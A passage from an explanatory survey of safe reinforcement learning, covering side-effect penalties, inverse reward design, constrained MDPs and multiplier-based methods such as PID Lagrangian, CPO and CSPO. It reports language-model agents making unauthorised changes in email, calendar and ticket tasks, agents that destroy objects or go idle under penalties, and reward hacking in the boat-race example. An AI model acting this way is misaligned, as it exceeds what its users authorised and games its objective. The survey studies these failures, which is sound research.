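In static levels, a penalty weight of 1 cuts damage to green cells by about 30% with a small loss of performance. In levels with spawners, the same penalty makes the agent destructive. The penalty counts new yellow cells as change, so the agent destroys them to restore the starting state, much as the agent in the restaurant removed the sushi. Even an idle agent would get a yellow score of about 0.1 from noise.

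Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a finer sweep of the penalty weight λ, using levels with spawners. While λ was small, changing it barely affected performance or safety. Once λ reached about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to near zero because the agent had stopped doing the task. Safety improved only after performance had fallen, so no setting was good at both, and at some settings both were poor. Wainwright and Eckersley's agents still scored 0.70 at λ = 0.5, so the 0.35 threshold is not fixed by the environment, but both sweeps end with an idle agent.

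On the harder task of creating patterns, Weights & Biases combined reward, speed and side effects into one score. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and every trained agent in the sweep scored lower. In a third task, where the agent only had to find the exit, the agent did not learn to walk through the robust yellow region instead of the fragile green one at any weight tested.

A better measure of deviation helps on some of these levels. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. They had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress its observations into one number, which served as that reward. When the task was to create patterns among spawners, the AUP agent earned 111% as much reward as an agent with no penalty and caused 39% as many side effects.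 An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned nothing on the same levels. Turner and colleagues suspect that AUP's penalty happened to work as a shaping reward, which would explain the improved performance.

AUP did less well on the other tasks. It cut side effects by only a quarter in an easy removal task, and in a crowded creation task it caused 63% of the side effects but also earned less reward. The starting-state penalty protected the green cells better on both, as expected in a world where only the agent changes anything. These tests used the same levels as training. AUP also remained sensitive to its penalty weight, λ. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids a fixed weight by raising it after each harmful action and lowering it after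 safe ones.

### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

Agents that work in office software also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage may also post a comment on the linked internal ticket. Each task has a list of authorised changes, and any other change counts as a violation. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal.

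The second figure overstates the problem for ordinary requests because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question but the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever the model does. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Success rates were still a poor guide to safety. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

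A list of what the agent may do catches effects that nobody foresaw, because anything not on the list is forbidden. This is practical here because the software records every change, which a robot's camera does not. Somebody also has to write the list for each task. The count ignores severity, so a stray comment adds as much to it as a cancelled series of meetings.

Turning such violations into a training signal brings back the problem of the idle agent. In the *RLVP* (2026) experiments, training with a penalty but no outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every run. The paper recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and rewarding compliant actions as well as penalizing forbidden ones. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that adding examples of bad tool use did no better than ordinary training on good examples alone, and that no version of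 the agent learned to ask when a contact's name was ambiguous.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of these penalties are added to a task reward that is taken as given. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the reward the designer wrote as evidence about the reward they meant. A designer checks that a reward produces good behaviour in the environments they have in mind, so the written reward is strong evidence of what they want in those environments but weak evidence of what they want in others.

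In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps the robot spends on dirt, grass and lava. The designer writes weights w̃ for a training environment M̃. Let φ̃ be the average features of a robot that follows w̃ there. The probability that the designer really meant the weights w is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\;P(w).$$

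P(w) is the probability of w before anyone saw the written reward. The exponential is large if the robot's training behaviour scores well under w. Z̃(w) adds up the same quantity for every reward the designer could have written, so the result depends on how well w̃ did compared with the alternatives. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

If the training environment has no lava, the robot takes zero steps on lava there whatever its reward. The weight on lava is then multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z̃(w), so it does not affect the likelihood. If P(w) treats the weights as independent, seeing the written reward leaves the robot's belief about the lava weight unchanged. A zero weight on lava in that reward is therefore not evidence that lava is harmless.

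Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the simple version, the robot had a sensor for each terrain. In the harder version, the robot instead received 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer intended a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a reward function to 1,000 samples of those three.

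The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. In the simple version, inverse reward design with cautious planning reliably kept the robot out, while a robot that took the written reward literally was liable to drive through. The results were similar when the reward used the 50 raw numbers. All methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to recognise the three known terrains and based the reward on its output. The classifier had to label lava as one of those three terrains, and there was a good chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target.

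### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A robot that represents its uncertainty about lava can still cross it. Maximising the expected return over all plausible rewards is the same as maximising the return under their average, which ignores the uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example with a shortcut through one unknown tile, whose reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The shortcut has an average return of 8.0 and the way around has 5.2, so an agent that maximises average return takes the shortcut. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7 and the agent goes around.

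Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights w_i from the posterior and choose the path ξ that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\xi^{*}=\arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_{i}\; w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

Taking the minimum separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path. With a separate minimum at each step, a single sample has to assign a low reward to only one terrain, rather than to all of them.

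The worst case also depends on what the robot compares each path with, so the designer again has to choose a baseline. Suppose path A is worth 5 under one plausible reward and 1 under another, while path B is worth 4 and 3. B has the better worst case. But measured relative to A, B is worth −1 or +2 and A is always worth 0, so A has the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several baselines, and the average features from training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

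A robot that plans this way avoids lava only because it is unfamiliar, so it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes agents that plan for the worst case among all true rewards that have a given correlation with the written one under a reference policy. These agents had better worst-case returns than those trained with an earlier method across five environments. But the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward could be in states the reference policy never visits, so a strictly cautious agent can't visit them either.

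With more evidence from the designer, the agent can be less cautious. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them into one estimate of the intended reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer chooses between candidate rewards or sets a few weights at a time, and the method picks the questions whose answers should be most informative.

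The inference takes a lot of computation because calculating Z̃(w) requires working out how a robot would behave under every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated Z̃(w) with a sample of rewards or with a formula borrowed from learning by demonstration, but they still had to solve planning problems, which limited them to small worlds.

The method also depends on the features. If the robot received each terrain as a colour code, probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would express "avoid lava", and inference could not find a reward outside the set of candidates. Krakovna and colleagues also object that the method assumes the written reward is right for the training environment. In the boat race it isn't, so inverse reward design would treat going back and forth over one arrow as evidence of what the designer wanted.

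## Why a fixed weighted sum cannot guarantee a safety limit

A penalty weight sets a price for harm, while a safety limit sets a maximum amount. Let J_r be a policy's expected task return and J_c its expected cost. With a penalty weight w, the aim of training is to find the policy π that achieves

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi).$$

With a safety limit d, the aim is

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

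The limit d doesn't appear in the first problem, so the trained agent's cost depends on w and on how much return the environment offers for extra risk. In the lava field, weights between about 2.33 and 49 produce the long route, which has a 1% risk, and lower weights produce the short route, which has a 10% risk. If the designer can accept a 5% risk, a weight above about 2.33 leaves part of that allowance unused, and a lower weight breaks the limit.

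### A trade-off that no weight can reach

A safety limit may have no matching weight. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example. A single variable x lies between 0 and π/2. The goal is to minimise a loss, cos x, while keeping a cost, sin x, at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. Raising x lowers the loss and raises the cost, so the best choice is the point where the cost reaches the limit, x = arcsin ε. With ε = 0.6, x is about 0.64 and the loss is 0.8.

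If we drop the limit and minimise cos x + c sin x for some fixed weight c, the lowest point is always at one end of the interval, because the function is concave (its graph bends downwards). The function equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2.

| Weight | Best x | Loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| c < 1 | π/2 | 0 | 1 |
| c = 1 | 0 or π/2 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| c > 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the weight, minimizing the weighted sum therefore either violates the limit or forces the cost all the way to zero. Textbooks recommend using the Lagrange multiplier as the weight, which makes the slopes of the loss and the weighted cost cancel at the constrained solution. With ε = 0.6, this weight is 0.75. But the slopes cancel there because the sum is at its maximum, 1.25, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = π/2.

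If both the loss and the cost are convex, a correct weight exists. Otherwise, a weighted sum can miss the parts of the trade-off curve between them that bulge toward higher loss and cost, as the quarter circle of cos x against sin x does. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a designer can't easily check for such a bulge, because finding the curve's shape around the limit requires solving the constrained problem first.

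### Tuning a weight, and quietly lowering it

Even where a correct weight exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. Ramirez and colleagues trained a neural network under the constraint that at least half of its parameters be zero. They needed seven full training runs to find a suitable weight, two to bracket it and five to narrow the range.

In another test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or higher. The weight that came closest to 70% met the requirement with 74% accuracy, while a method that adjusts the weight during training reached 84%. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

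A weight that works for one task also rarely works for another, because its effect depends on the scale of the other terms in the sum. With a weight of 3, the lava robot takes the long route if that route carries a 1% risk, but the short route if the long one carries a 3% risk. A 5% limit sets the same maximum risk in both cases.

Their third argument is about accountability. If developers use a penalty to enforce a rule that a language model must never give unsafe answers, training may produce a model that is slightly more helpful but gives a few unsafe answers, although nobody decided to allow them. Raising a limit from 0 to 1% openly relaxes a requirement, whereas lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. In the lava field, lowering the weight from 50 to 40 turns a robot that never moves into one that falls on 1% of its trips. Publishing the measured failure rate would make such a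 change visible, but readers would still need a stated limit to judge that rate against.

Ramirez and colleagues restrict their argument to non-negotiable requirements. A penalty may work better for a soft preference or a quantity with no clear threshold. They also accept that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model may meet a limit on its training data but violate it on new data, though this can also happen with penalties.

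They also exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the excess over the limit. In the cosine example, such a method would minimise cos x + c·max(0, sin x − 0.6). This equals 0.8 at the correct x and 0.4c at π/2, so any weight c above 2 gives the right answer.

### Mixing policies makes the trade-off convex

Reinforcement learning seems to avoid the cosine problem because an agent can choose at random between policies. If it picks one of two policies before each episode, its expected return and expected cost are weighted averages of the two policies' values, with the selection probabilities as weights. Varying those probabilities traces the straight line between the two policies on a plot of return against cost, so the set of attainable pairs is convex.

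Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains the same fact without the coin. Every policy has an *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The possible occupancy measures are the non-negative solutions to a finite set of linear equations, so they form a convex set. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so finding the highest-return policy within a cost limit is a linear program. In a linear program, every attainable limit has a matching weight.

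Suppose the limit in the lava field is 5%, and the robot takes the short route with probability p and the long route otherwise. Its chance of falling is 0.01 + 0.09p, which reaches 0.05 at p = 4/9. Its return is then 0.49 + 0.21 × 4/9, or about 0.583, the highest of any policy within the limit. The matching weight is 7/3, the point at which the robot switches between the two routes.

| Policy | Task return | Chance of falling | Score at w = 2.3 | Score at w = 7/3 | Score at w = 2.4 |
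|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.700 | 0.10 | **0.4700** | 0.4667 | 0.4600 |
| Long route | 0.490 | 0.01 | 0.4670 | 0.4667 | **0.4660** |
| Short route 4/9 of the time | 0.583 | 0.05 | 0.4683 | 0.4667 | 0.4633 |

At a weight of 7/3, the short route, the long route and every mixture of them score the same. Training at this weight may produce the best mixture, but it may also produce the short route, which carries twice the permitted risk. At any other weight, one of the pure routes scores higher than the mixture.

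The designer can use the matching weight to calculate the highest return possible within the limit, but not to identify the policy that earns it. Adding the weight times the limit to the common score gives 0.467 + 7/3 × 0.05 = 0.583, the return of the best mixture.

Szepesvári calls the belief that the right weight is enough "the scalarization fallacy". A fixed weighted sum produces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, which always has a best policy that involves no randomness. If every best policy under the limit is random, this non-random solution to the weighted problem is wrong for the designer. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but the equal mixture is the only strategy that an opponent cannot exploit.

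Penalising the excess worked for the cosine and would break this tie too. If the penalty is on the amount by which the *average* risk exceeds 5%, any weight above 7/3 makes the 4/9 mixture the only optimal policy. But a reward function can't compute that penalty from a single episode, in which the robot either falls or doesn't, because the excess depends on the whole policy.

### When the designer doesn't want a coin toss

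A robot that meets the limit by mixing routes takes a 10% risk on four trips in nine. That may be fine if the limit covers a fleet's yearly losses, but if each trip carries a different passenger, the designer may want every trip to stay within 5%. The long route is then the best of the three choices, and a fixed weight can lead the robot to choose it.

This works only because the field has no suitable route in between. If it also had a middle route of 8 steps with a 5% chance of a fall, that route's return would be 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. This beats the long route's 0.49, so the middle route would be the best single route within the limit. But 0.55 is below the 0.583 that the mixture earns at the same risk, so whatever the weight, either the short or the long route scores higher than the middle one. Ruling out mixtures brings back the dent from the cosine example.

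Szepesvári gives other reasons for avoiding randomness. Decisions are harder to explain, and it is harder to hold anyone accountable for them, when what a customer sees or what a car does is left to chance. But the best deterministic policy can be much worse than the best randomised one, and even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard. Little randomness is needed, since with n limits some best policy randomises in at most n states. The lava robot needs only one random choice, at the start.

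An average limit can also make the best behaviour in one state depend on how often episodes start in another, whereas in an ordinary problem one policy is best from every starting state. Szepesvári shows this with two states. In the left state, moving right earns 1 in task reward but −1 on a second, safety-related reward, and staying earns 0 on both. In the right state, the agent earns 1 on both whatever it does. Only the first step counts, and the average safety reward must not be negative. If half of the episodes start on the left, the agent can always move right, because the episodes that start on the right earn enough safety reward to offset the −1. If 80% start on the left, it can move right in only a quarter of them.

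### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same kind of tie in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, R₁ and R₂, and should spend the rest in a third place, R₀. From R₀ it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to R₀. A fair coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

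A weighted sum turns this into a single reward by giving the agent 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent does best by spending half of its time in R₀, which leaves too little for R₁ and R₂. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, it does best by staying in R₁ forever. The coin-tossing policy is optimal only when both weights are exactly 1, but then every step earns the same reward, so every other policy is optimal too, including one that never leaves R₁.

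The problem doesn't come from randomness, since an agent with a memory could meet both requirements exactly by repeating the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂, and that policy also ties with all the others. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such problems are probably widespread, because constrained problems often have random solutions while weighted ones always have a solution without randomness. They propose to keep adjusting the weights while the agent acts.

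### Why a hard limit breaks the axioms

These ties concern weighted sums of a given reward and cost. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al.) uses an example with four possible histories to show why no other reward can express the limit either. In the example, the task reward should be as high as possible, and the average safety reward must not be negative.

| History | Task reward | Safety reward |
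|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even gamble between RL and RR averages 0.5 on the task and 0 on safety, so it is allowed. LL for certain scores −1 on safety, so it is not allowed, and the designer prefers the gamble. If a coin toss replaces each option with RR half of the time, the gamble averages 0.25 on the task and 0.5 on safety, while the LL option averages 0.5 and 0. Both are now allowed, and the designer prefers the LL option. Mixing the same outcome into both options has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom.

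Continuity fails as well. The gamble between RL and RR is better than an even gamble between LR and RR, which is allowed but earns nothing on the task, and both are better than LL. Continuity requires some mixture of the best option and the worst to be exactly as good as the middle one. But adding even a small chance of LL to the best option breaks the limit, and adding none leaves it strictly better than the middle one. (Bowling and colleagues name RR as the worst option, but in their own table RR meets the limit. The argument works with LL.)

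The lava robot's 5% risk limit has the same effect. The designer prefers the long route because the short one breaks the limit. If the robot stays at home on half of its days, the short route's risk falls to 5%, which is within the limit. The designer then prefers the short route, because it returns 0.35 and the long route returns 0.245.

It can be disputed whether this counts against rewards or against limits. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with limits. Bowling and colleagues' axioms define which goals count as rational, and a hard limit on an average does not. Their position is convincing for a passenger, since the days when the robot stays at home don't make today's trip any safer. But a fleet manager with a fixed budget for losses can accept more risk per trip if there are fewer trips, so the position is less convincing there.

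### Which goals a single reward can rank

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for three kinds of task. It requires the reward to rank *all* policies as the designer would, using the same states, actions and discount factor.

- *Multi-objective tasks* combine several rewards. A single reward can express such a task only if some weighted sum of those rewards already does. "Maximise the task return subject to a threshold" fails this test except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.
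- *Risk-sensitive tasks* favour reliable outcomes, such as a certain return of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the return. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, no per-step reward can reproduce such a curve over all conceivable histories. Any reward that ranks those histories in the same order has a return that is merely a rescaled and shifted copy of the original.
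- *Modal tasks* depend on what the agent *could* do, as in "always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, but no ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal part makes no difference.

Skalse and Abate classify reachability-based side-effect penalties as partly modal. A designer could replace such a penalty with a list of the states from which the agent can't return, but would have to make a new list for each environment.

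Requiring a reward to rank every policy correctly is a strong test. A weaker test requires it only to make one chosen policy optimal, and some reward always passes if that policy uses no memory or randomness. Skalse and Abate defend the stronger test by arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. The weaker test wouldn't help with the 4/9 mixture, because that policy is random.

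### When a large enough penalty is sufficient

Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that designers should look for a better reward function instead of adding a second signal and a new learning objective. Their Minmax penalty is meant to ensure that the optimal policy has the lowest possible chance of an unsafe ending. The objections to fixed weights mostly don't apply to that aim, because the lowest attainable risk lies at the end of the trade-off curve, and a range of weights reaches it.

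Suppose the lava robot can't end an episode by stopping, and loses reward at every step until it reaches the goal or falls. The long route then has the lowest risk, and any penalty above 7/3 makes the robot take it. A high enough penalty also enforces a risk limit of zero when a safe route exists, such as the bridge across the lava.

Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can express a strict "safety first, task second" ranking, except in degenerate cases. Their result is consistent with that of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who only need the *best* policy to be safe. With stopping allowed again and a penalty of 100, the robot's best choice is to stop, as a strict safety-first rule requires. But the two rankings can still differ on other policies. A policy that takes the short route 9.99% of the time and otherwise stops has one fall fewer per 100,000 trips than the long route, but returns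 0.07 instead of 0.49. A strict safety-first ranking puts this policy ahead, while the penalised reward puts the long route ahead. Most designers would probably prefer the penalised reward's ranking.

The reply does not cover a chosen level of risk or requirements like those in the monitoring problem. A designer who will accept a 5% risk does not want a penalty that minimizes the risk, which in the original lava field produces a robot that never moves.

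Nangue Tasse and colleagues also object that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, and that methods with limits still exceed those limits too often in practice. The first objection also applies to their own method, since somebody has to identify the unsafe states before the agent can be penalised for them. The second is a fair criticism of the algorithms, as none of the four in Wagner and colleagues' comparison reached its target of zero cost. A better algorithm can fix that failure, but no algorithm that maximises a fixed weighted sum can single out the 4/9 mixture.

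## Separating cost from reward and learning its weight

A designer with a safety limit can keep the cost out of the reward and let training find the cost's weight. The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines it as an ordinary Markov decision process, with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward, plus cost functions C₁, …, C_m and a limit d_i for each. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those that keep the expected total of every cost within its limit.

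A cost function has the same blind spots as a reward function. If its only input is a camera image, it can't penalize harm outside the frame.

### The multiplier loop

The most common way to train such an agent repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, recording rewards and costs separately.
2. Estimate the expected cost J_c from the batch.
3. Raise the multiplier λ if J_c is above the limit d, and lower it if J_c is below.
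4. Adjust the policy to increase J_r − λJ_c, where J_r is the task return.

The rule for the third step is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + K\,(J_c - d)\},$$

where K sets how fast the multiplier moves. Within one round the agent trains on an ordinary weighted sum, but the limit now influences the weight.

Suppose the lava robot has a risk limit of 5%, K is 10, and each round of training finds the best route for the current multiplier. The short route has a 10% risk, so it raises the multiplier by 10 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.5. The long route has a 1% risk, so it lowers the multiplier by 0.4. The robot switches routes when the multiplier crosses 7/3, or about 2.33.

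| Round | Multiplier | Route | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | Short | +0.5 each |
| 6 | 2.5 | Long | −0.4 |
| 7 | 2.1 | Short | +0.5 |
| 8 | 2.6 | Long | −0.4 |
| 9 | 2.2 | Short | +0.5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | Long | −0.4 |
| 11 | 2.3 | Short | +0.5 |
| 12 | 2.8 | Long | −0.4 |
| 13 | 2.4 | Long | −0.4 |
| 14 | 2.0 | Short | +0.5 |

Round 15 starts at 2.5 again, so the last nine rounds repeat forever. The robot takes the short route in four of them, which gives an average risk of exactly 5% and an average return of 0.583. These averages match the best mixture of routes, but no single round produces that mixture. A designer who stops training after round 14 gets a robot with twice the permitted risk.

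The first five rounds also break the limit, because the multiplier starts at zero. A smaller K makes this period longer. With K = 1, the robot takes the short route for 47 rounds before it first switches.

The example assumes that the designer knows each route's risk exactly. If the risk is instead estimated from only 20 trips per round, a robot on the short route has a 12% chance of finishing them all without a fall, in which case the rule would lower the multiplier. If the limit is zero, the measured cost can't be below it, so the multiplier can only go up. In the lava field it would rise past 49 and the robot would stop moving for good.

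### Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

Most tests of these methods use Safety Gym, the OpenAI suite from the first section, or its 2023 successor, Safety Gymnasium. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the original. The robots range from a point to Doggo, a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Each robot senses its own joint positions and speeds, and detects the direction and distance of hazards and goals through a coarse imitation of lidar (laser ranging). It earns a small reward for moving towards the goal and a large one for reaching it. A new goal then appears, and the episode continues to 1,000 steps.

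Touching a hazard adds to the cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot down. The suite places hazards at random in each episode, often between the robot and its goal, so the most direct way to earn reward often adds to the cost. In the Button tasks, the robot has to press the right button, and pressing a wrong one also adds to the cost.

Safety Gymnasium keeps these navigation tasks and adds running robots that earn reward for speed but incur a cost for going too fast. The usual cost limit is 25 per episode, so if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a robot can spend 25 of its 1,000 steps in a hazard and still count as safe.

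### Damping the multiplier

The robot in the lava example changed routes at once, but a neural network changes gradually, so it responds late and the multiplier overshoots. Stooke and colleagues explain this with control theory. The plain rule adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. The policy then becomes more cautious than it needs to be, the multiplier slowly falls, and the cost climbs again.

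Their remedy borrows the PID controller, a standard device in engineering. Let Δ = J_c − d be the current excess, I the running sum of past excesses (never below zero), and ∂ the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The multiplier is then

$$\lambda = \max\{0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\}.$$

When K_P and K_D are zero, this update is the plain rule. Suppose the limit is 25, K_I is 0.01, K_P is 0.1, and the cost jumps from 25 to 45. The plain rule raises the multiplier by 0.2 per round while the cost stays at 45. The K_P term immediately adds 2, and this addition shrinks as the cost falls. The K_D term responds to a rising cost even below the limit, so it can slow the rise before the cost reaches the limit.

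The plain rule produced swings or overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments that Stooke and colleagues tried. Adding the K_P term damped both and kept returns high. Raising K_I alone also removed the swings, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and returns fell. Across four environments, the K_P term reduced total violations during training for every K_I below 0.1, which makes K_I easier to choose.

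If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the multiplier on the cost must also be ten times larger, and a controller with the old settings adjusts it too slowly. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost's effect on each update to match the reward's. Learning was then nearly identical with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

Others have not always reproduced the gain. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after much tuning. On one car task, both achieved a return of 2.91. PID lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th-percentile cost from 64 to 83.

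### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues removed the multiplier's memory altogether. Their method, CPO, works out a new multiplier for each update. It uses data from the current policy π_k to predict the cost of a slightly different policy π:

$$J_c(\pi) \approx J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right].$$

Here A_c is how much more future cost an action brings than the current policy's average, and the expectation covers states that π_k visits and actions that π would choose there. CPO picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. It searches only a *trust region*, the set of policies whose average divergence from π_k is at most δ, because the prediction is unreliable further away. If no policy in the region meets the limit, the update aims only to reduce cost.

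The method has a guarantee on the worst violation after an update:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This is weaker than it sounds. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound says nothing once ε is above about 0.07.

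In practice, CPO did much better than the bound. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle wider than the safe area, or to collect apples among bombs. CPO brought the cost almost straight to the limit and kept it near there. With a learned multiplier, the cost usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In one run, a four-legged robot's cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, at around update 350, and then rose too sharply for the multiplier to adjust in time. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could substantially reduce the return.

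On the same four-legged robot, a fixed penalty weight of 1 gave an agent with huge costs, and a fixed weight of 5 gave one that never learned to earn any reward.

CPO's advantage did not hold up on Safety Gym, where simple multiplier methods matched or beat it in the original comparison (Ray et al., 2019). *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) gives a likely reason. CPO replaces the return, the cost and the trust region with simple local approximations, then solves the resulting problem only approximately. The errors often put the policy over the cost limit, and the recovery steps waste data. The paper's own method, FOCOPS, first finds the best updated policy without requiring that a network be able to represent it, then fits the network to that policy. It returns to the plain multiplier rule to set the weight on cost.

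### A bonus for staying inside the limit

Many penalty methods do nothing until the agent breaks the limit, so the training signal changes abruptly there. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, smooth the change with a method called IP3O. If x is the excess over the limit, IP3O subtracts η times the following quantity from the training objective:

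$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

Above the limit, this is an ordinary penalty on the excess. Below the limit, f is negative, so the agent gets a bonus for a lower cost. The bonus levels off at ηα, so the agent gains little from being far safer than required.

Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that IP3O has the same solutions as the original constrained problem whenever η is at least the correct multiplier. The lava field is a counterexample. The correct multiplier there is 7/3, but with η = 14/3 and α = 0.02, the bonus for lowering the risk just below 5% is about twice the task return lost by doing so. The best policy under IP3O therefore lowers the risk to about 3.6% and returns 0.551 instead of 0.583. The proof is wrong because it understates how large the bonus can be for policies inside the limit.

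The unused allowance may help in practice, since a noisy policy with a target below the limit will exceed the limit less often. IP3O had the fewest violations overall on the running tasks and on another set of navigation tasks. But α is a new setting to tune, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 on two running robots led to higher rewards and frequent violations.

### Correcting harder where cost responds slowly

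Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the plain multiplier and add a temporary boost when the agent is over the limit. If g = J_c − d is positive, the agent trains with the weight

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\, g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

where ∇g measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy's parameters and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With α = 0.3 and an excess of 10, the boost is about 3 if the gradient's size is 1, but only 0.03 if it is 10. The correction is strong where the cost barely responds and gentle where a large step would overshoot. It vanishes within the limit, so the solutions of the constrained problem stay the same.

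Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table gives average returns at the end of training for five of the tasks, with costs in brackets.

| Task | Plain multiplier | PID | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (speed limit) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Hopper (speed limit) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,692 (7.1) |
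| PointGoal | 21.78 (22.0) | 6.36 (25.1) | 22.58 (26.9) | 23.79 (23.7) |
| CarGoal | 27.70 (26.8) | 6.23 (24.6) | 26.67 (27.4) | 27.11 (24.0) |
| PointButton | 9.05 (24.1) | 1.39 (24.0) | 7.02 (25.0) | 10.15 (24.4) |

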